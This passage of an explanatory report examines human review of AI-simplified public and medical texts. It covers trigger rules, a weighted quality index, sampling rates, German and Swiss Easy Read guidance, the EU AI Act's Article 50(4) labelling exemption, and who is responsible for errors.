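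Some signals in this loop are ambiguous. Moreno and Martínez treat frequent use of a text's built-in glossary as confirmation that readers use the support on offer, but readers may also open it often because the text is too hard.

### One word in a notice about hunting

Moreno and Martínez illustrate the framework with a Spanish sentence about hunting and fishing in the Madrid region. These activities require "una serie de trámites" ("a series of administrative procedures"), including getting a licence. The model replaces "trámites" with "papeleos", a colloquial word for paperwork. A trigger rule sends the sentence to a reviewer, who finds the word too casual and imprecise for an official text. The approved version uses "varios trámites administrativos" ("several administrative procedures").

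The example comes without scores and doesn't identify the rule that caught the word. It can't have been the readability rule above, because the usual version of the Fernández-Huerta formula is:

score = 206.84 − 60 × (syllables per word) − 1.02 × (words per sentence)

The original sentence has 27 words and 53 syllables, so it scores about 62. Replacing "trámites" with "papeleos" adds one syllable, which lowers the score to about 59 if nothing else changes. Both scores are far below 80, so the rule would not trigger a review. A rule protecting glossary terms would catch the substitution, and Moreno and Martínez mention such rules as a possible addition.

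The correction is also debatable. It restores the word the model was trying to simplify and adds a longer one, so a reader who didn't know "trámites" is no better off. A short explanation, such as "trámites (things you have to do at a public office)", would keep the official term and help the reader. The framework's checklist pairs clear wording with comprehension tests, but in this example no target reader sees the sentence.

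### What the trigger rules let through

The readability rule sends a text to a reviewer only if it is very easy to read and its meaning has moved too far from the source, so a text with a readability score of 79 is not flagged however much its meaning has changed. Requiring only one of the two conditions would be worse, because every very easy text would then go to a reviewer. It would be better to set a minimum BERTScore, which measures closeness to the source, for texts at every reading level. Even that would miss a wrong deadline, which barely lowers the score.

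A second rule is meant to catch the deletion of essential information. It sends the text to a reviewer if a measure named "SARI_deletions" is above 0.40 and AlignScore is below 0.80. AlignScore checks whether the statements in the simplified text follow from the source. Suppose the model leaves out "An adult must stay with you overnight" and reproduces the rest of the sedation leaflet correctly. Every remaining statement follows from the source, so AlignScore stays high and the rule misses the omission.

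The other half of the rule is also puzzling. If "SARI_deletions" means the deletion part of SARI, a high value shows that the model deleted what a human editor would have deleted, which is not a cause for concern. A third rule, for poor structure, has no thresholds yet.

Moreno and Martínez intend offices to adjust the thresholds to their subject and readers, which is essential because the same score can mean different things in different projects. In *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions* (Vehomäki and Kaski, 2026), a Finnish study of texts about software security, simplifications that had been through rounds of expert feedback averaged a BERTScore of 0.60. A text with that score would count as unfaithful under the 0.85 threshold. BERTScore values depend on the language model used to compute them and on how they are scaled, so each office needs to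 find its own threshold by scoring texts that people have already checked.

### A quality index that hides poor fidelity

The framework also combines three scores, each between 0 and 1, into one index:

index = 0.4 × readability + 0.3 × fidelity + 0.3 × structure

Fidelity means closeness to the source. Consider two invented texts:

| | Readability | Fidelity | Structure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
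| Text A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.815 |
| Text B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

Text A changes far more of the source's meaning, but its index is only 0.01 lower. With a pass mark of 0.80, both texts would pass. With these weights, a gain of 0.3 in readability cancels a loss of 0.4 in fidelity. A perfectly readable and well-structured text with a fidelity of zero would still score 0.70.

Moreno and Martínez describe the weights as a starting point, and they use separate trigger rules to protect fidelity rather than relying on the index alone. If the rules and the index use the same measures, Text A has a readability score of 95 and a BERTScore of 0.55, so the readability rule sends it to a reviewer. That rule would not catch the text if its readability score were 79. The index would then be about 0.75, and whether anyone read the text would depend on the pass mark and the other rules.

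The checklist has a similar weakness. A text complies if it satisfies at least two-thirds of the dimensions, which means four out of six:

- clear words
- simple sentences
- clear structure
- relevance, which includes keeping essential information
- aids such as glossaries and pictograms
- adaptation of the prompt or model

A housing letter that has lost its deadline fails on relevance but can pass overall. If the deadline is wrong instead of missing, the letter may not fail on any dimension, because none explicitly covers factual accuracy. The last dimension concerns how the office set up the model, so a bad letter can gain points for a good prompt. An expert can presumably still reject a text that reaches the pass mark, but a hurried reviewer may accept it because it passed. An office can avoid this by making some items compulsory, so that one wrong dose or missing deadline fails the text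 even if the rest is good.

### Samples and compulsory reviews

Moreno and Martínez add three safeguards:

- People review a sample of 5–10% of the outputs, even when the system approves texts automatically.
- Human review is mandatory after a change of model or policy, though it's unclear whether this means every text or only a sample.
- The system may not automatically approve high-risk content, such as drug doses in a discharge summary or legal warnings in a contract.

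Suppose an office simplifies 1,000 texts and 20 of them are faulty. A random 10% sample will contain two of the faulty texts on average, and the other 18 will go out unreviewed. The chance that the sample contains no faulty texts is 12%, and it rises to 35% with a 5% sample. If the reviewer overlooks two-thirds of the faulty texts, as the physicians in the study of replies to patients did on average, a 10% sample will uncover fewer than one of the 20 on average.

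Sampling is more useful for noticing that a system has become much worse. If a model update raises the number of faulty texts from 20 to 200, a sample of 100 will contain about 20 faulty ones instead of two, and the office will probably notice even if the reviewer misses most of them. Small changes are harder to detect, because two faulty texts in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%.

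The ban on automatic approval offers more protection, because somebody reads every text that contains a dose or a legal warning. But the system has to recognise these texts, and it should check the source to do so. If the model has dropped the dose, a filter that reads only the simplified version could approve it as harmless.

Nobody has tested the framework in deployment. Moreno and Martínez illustrate it with the sentence about hunting and leave validation in other subjects to future work. It is therefore unknown what share of texts the rules would send to reviewers, or how many faulty ones would go unreviewed.

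### Comparing instructions with the patient's data

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, apply similar ideas to the medication instructions that patients receive after a consultation. Their system is meant for readers such as people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. It calls a reviewer if, for example:

- the text is too hard for the patient's profile
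- the instructions contradict the medication data on the dose, the time or the way to take the drug
- a safety warning is missing

The second check is more precise than a similarity score because it detects when the data have 20 mg and the instructions have 40 mg, however similar the sentences are. A housing office could check the deadlines in its letters against its case system in the same way. The method works only for facts recorded as data, and the reason for a warning is often not recorded.

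The paper also divides the work between domain experts, accessibility specialists and end users, while the people who run the system adjust the thresholds. A log records which signal triggered a review, which part of the text it concerned and who had to resolve it. Supervisors look for patterns in these records, such as reviewers repeatedly overruling the same kind of warning.

Jerry and colleagues want to avoid both approving texts on scores alone and manually reviewing every text. Their policy sends any text with a safety-critical passage to a person before release. Nearly every medication instruction has such a passage, so the policy may not save much work for medication texts. Selective review would save more time on texts with less at stake, but the safety of the unread texts would then depend on detectors that often miss omissions. Jerry and colleagues report no user study and acknowledge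 that they still need to test how well the automatic signals match human judgements.

### German and Swiss guidance

Official guidance in Germany and Switzerland bases review decisions on a text's purpose and uses no scores. In the 2025 German guide, the main criterion is how long people will use the text. Only urgent, short-lived messages may skip the test with target readers.

The Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales advises checking that the draft always uses the same name for the same thing, explains technical terms correctly, and gets numbers, times, dates and names right. Organisations that cannot afford everything they planned should produce fewer texts and do them well. Compared with producing everything by machine and reviewing a sample, this prevents unchecked errors but leaves more documents without an accessible version.

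The Swiss *Leitfaden für Verwaltungen zur Erstellung von Informationen in Leichter Sprache*, a guide for public administrations updated in June 2026, tells an authority to check the content of every Easy Read text it receives from a translator, before testing the text with readers or having it translated into other languages. This order makes sense because an error in the first version would otherwise spread to the French and Italian ones. The authority must then check those versions too.

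The Swiss guide is more flexible about testing with target readers. It says that time pressure can make test groups impractical and recommends them above all for important texts, such as those that directly affect people's health or legal situation. If an authority has many texts on one topic, testing a selection can be enough. Testing one letter about housing benefit may well reveal a confusing term that appears in all of them. But it cannot show that the deadlines in the other letters are right, so testing a selection is suitable for checking comprehension but not accuracy.

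In one Swiss test, readers took the German word "Urne" to mean a funeral urn, but in the text it meant a ballot box. An automatic comparison with the source would not catch this, because the same word could appear in both texts.

The guide estimates the cost at 150 to 300 Swiss francs per page of 1,650 characters, including the test with readers. This cost helps explain why the guide tells authorities to choose their texts carefully.

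The two countries also differ in how they mark AI texts. In Germany, a lasting text that has passed a translator's check and the test with readers may carry a quality seal and needs no notice about AI. The Swiss guide reserves its Easy Read icon for texts by trained specialists and prohibits it on purely AI-generated ones. The word "purely" suggests that an AI draft might qualify if a specialist thoroughly revises it, but the guide does not specify how much revision is enough.

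### Review or a label under EU law

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports a grace period until 2 December for some systems, but this concerned the separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI output.

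Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a text counts as reviewed only if one or more people with relevant knowledge of the subject deliberately examine its substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval are not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

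The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The official page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

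The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article and an AI-supported translation. An Easy Read version that a model makes of a public health notice therefore very likely falls under the rule as well. This has several consequences for the designs above:

- If an office reviews a 10% sample, it has to label the other 90%, because automatic scores do not count as review.
- A test with target readers does not replace the fact-check.
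- If the office uses AI to reword a sentence that test readers found difficult, a person has to review the text again.
- The German guide's advice that a checked text needs no notice is safe only if the checker knows the subject, which a translator may not.

| | Who checks the content | Test with target readers | Marking of AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| German guide (2025) | A translator, or the publisher if the text is urgent | Yes, except for urgent, short-lived texts | Notice on urgent texts that skip the test |
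| Swiss guide (2026) | The authority | Mainly for important texts | No Easy Read icon on purely AI-generated texts |
| Article 50(4) | Somebody with knowledge of the subject, if the publisher wants to avoid the label | Not required | Label on public-interest texts without human review |

The law doesn't require review, since a publisher can always choose to label the text instead. Readers who cannot read the source cannot act on a label's warning to be careful. They should at least be able to understand the label, and the European Commission wants it to be easy to understand for people with disabilities when they are part of the expected audience.

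The rule also leaves out many of the texts that can do the most harm, because it covers only published text and the guidelines exclude private correspondence. A simplified discharge letter or a housing office's letter to one tenant therefore needs neither a review nor a label under Article 50(4), although an error in it could harm the recipient's health or finances. An organisation has to set its own rules for these texts.

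### Who answers for a missing detail

Vehomäki and Kaski warn that if a system leaves an important detail out of a simplified security report, it could create a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but nobody clearly has to answer for it. The maker of the model never saw the report, the organisation may have trusted the software, and the reader had no way to notice the omission.

In the study, GPT-4o simplified 40 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, and in one it rounded the version number 4.3000000025 to 4.3. Readers need the exact number to check whether their software is at risk. In the first round, 12 people with knowledge of cyber security accepted only five of the 40 simplifications. A text was accepted only if more than 80% of the reviewers agreed that it was easier and kept its meaning, and none disagreed. The other 35 were not necessarily wrong, but they lacked convincing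 support from the people who would have to vouch for them.

For texts that rely on the exemption in Article 50(4), a person or organisation must hold legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission wants the responsible party's contact details to be easy to find, which would help readers know where to complain. For texts outside the rule, an office can voluntarily name a contact in every letter.

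Responsibility is less meaningful if the person who holds it cannot do the job. A clerk who has to approve 40 letters in an afternoon is blamed for errors they had no time to find. The manager who sets the quota should share the blame. A log like the one Jerry and colleagues propose could help settle such cases by showing whether the system flagged the passage and who approved it.

Organisations can also push the risk of errors onto readers. The *Leitfaden für Verwaltungen* describes Easy Read information as explanatory and not legally binding. This prevents loose paraphrases from changing the law, but it can harm individual readers. If the original letter gives a tenant 14 days and the simplified one says 40, the office could insist on the deadline that the tenant was unable to read. An authority that sends out a wrong simplification should at least extend the deadline.

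Vehomäki and Kaski add that organisations should not write complicated originals just because readers can run them through a simplifier. That would make readers responsible for understanding the text and for the errors of whatever tool they choose.

### When patients simplify letters themselves

Many people already run their letters through a simplifier. In *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, a letter to *JMIR AI*, Dave (2026) objects that research often fails to distinguish between two situations. A hospital that simplifies a leaflet before publication can have an expert check it. A patient who pastes a letter into a chatbot at home wants an answer immediately and has no one to review it.

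Dave's example is Miftaroski and colleagues' study of German patient information. The researchers used public models with simple prompts, as a patient might, but concluded that experts should review the results. A hospital can use that advice, but it is nearly useless to the patient.

The study gives little reassurance about human review, even where reviewers are available. Three people with a background in medical informatics looked for statements that were false or out of context, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.264). Miftaroski and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Dave replies that the kappa alone cannot show whether the texts were ambiguous or the reviewers had different knowledge and standards.

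Dave wants researchers to state in advance which situation they are studying. For a hospital's texts, they should test whether experts reliably find important omissions and distortions, and whether AI plus review is better than having a person write the text. For patients using AI on their own, they should test whether people understand the answer, notice errors in it, know what to do next and trust it no more than it deserves.

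In a third situation, between these two, a hospital could add a "simplify" button to its patient portal and let the model answer without a review. Patients may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the text, because the hospital chose the tool and the hospital's name is on the page. Yet the labelling rule in Article 50(4) probably doesn't apply, because the European Commission excludes a chatbot's summary that only the person who requested it can see. The hospital should state beside the button that nobody has checked the answer, and should switch the button off for passages about doses and warnings unless a reviewed explanation is available.

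Trigger rules and samples cannot protect patients who use their own chatbot, because the hospital never sees the output. The hospital can still make the original letter safer to simplify by putting the dose, the next appointment and the warning signs in plain words at the top. Patients then depend less on the model for the facts that matter most. The *Leitfaden für Verwaltungen* also recommends telling readers whom they can ask and giving several ways to get in touch, such as telephone and email. For a patient who is unsure whether "anti-inflammatory pain medications" include the ibuprofen in the cupboard, a phone call may be the only human check available.
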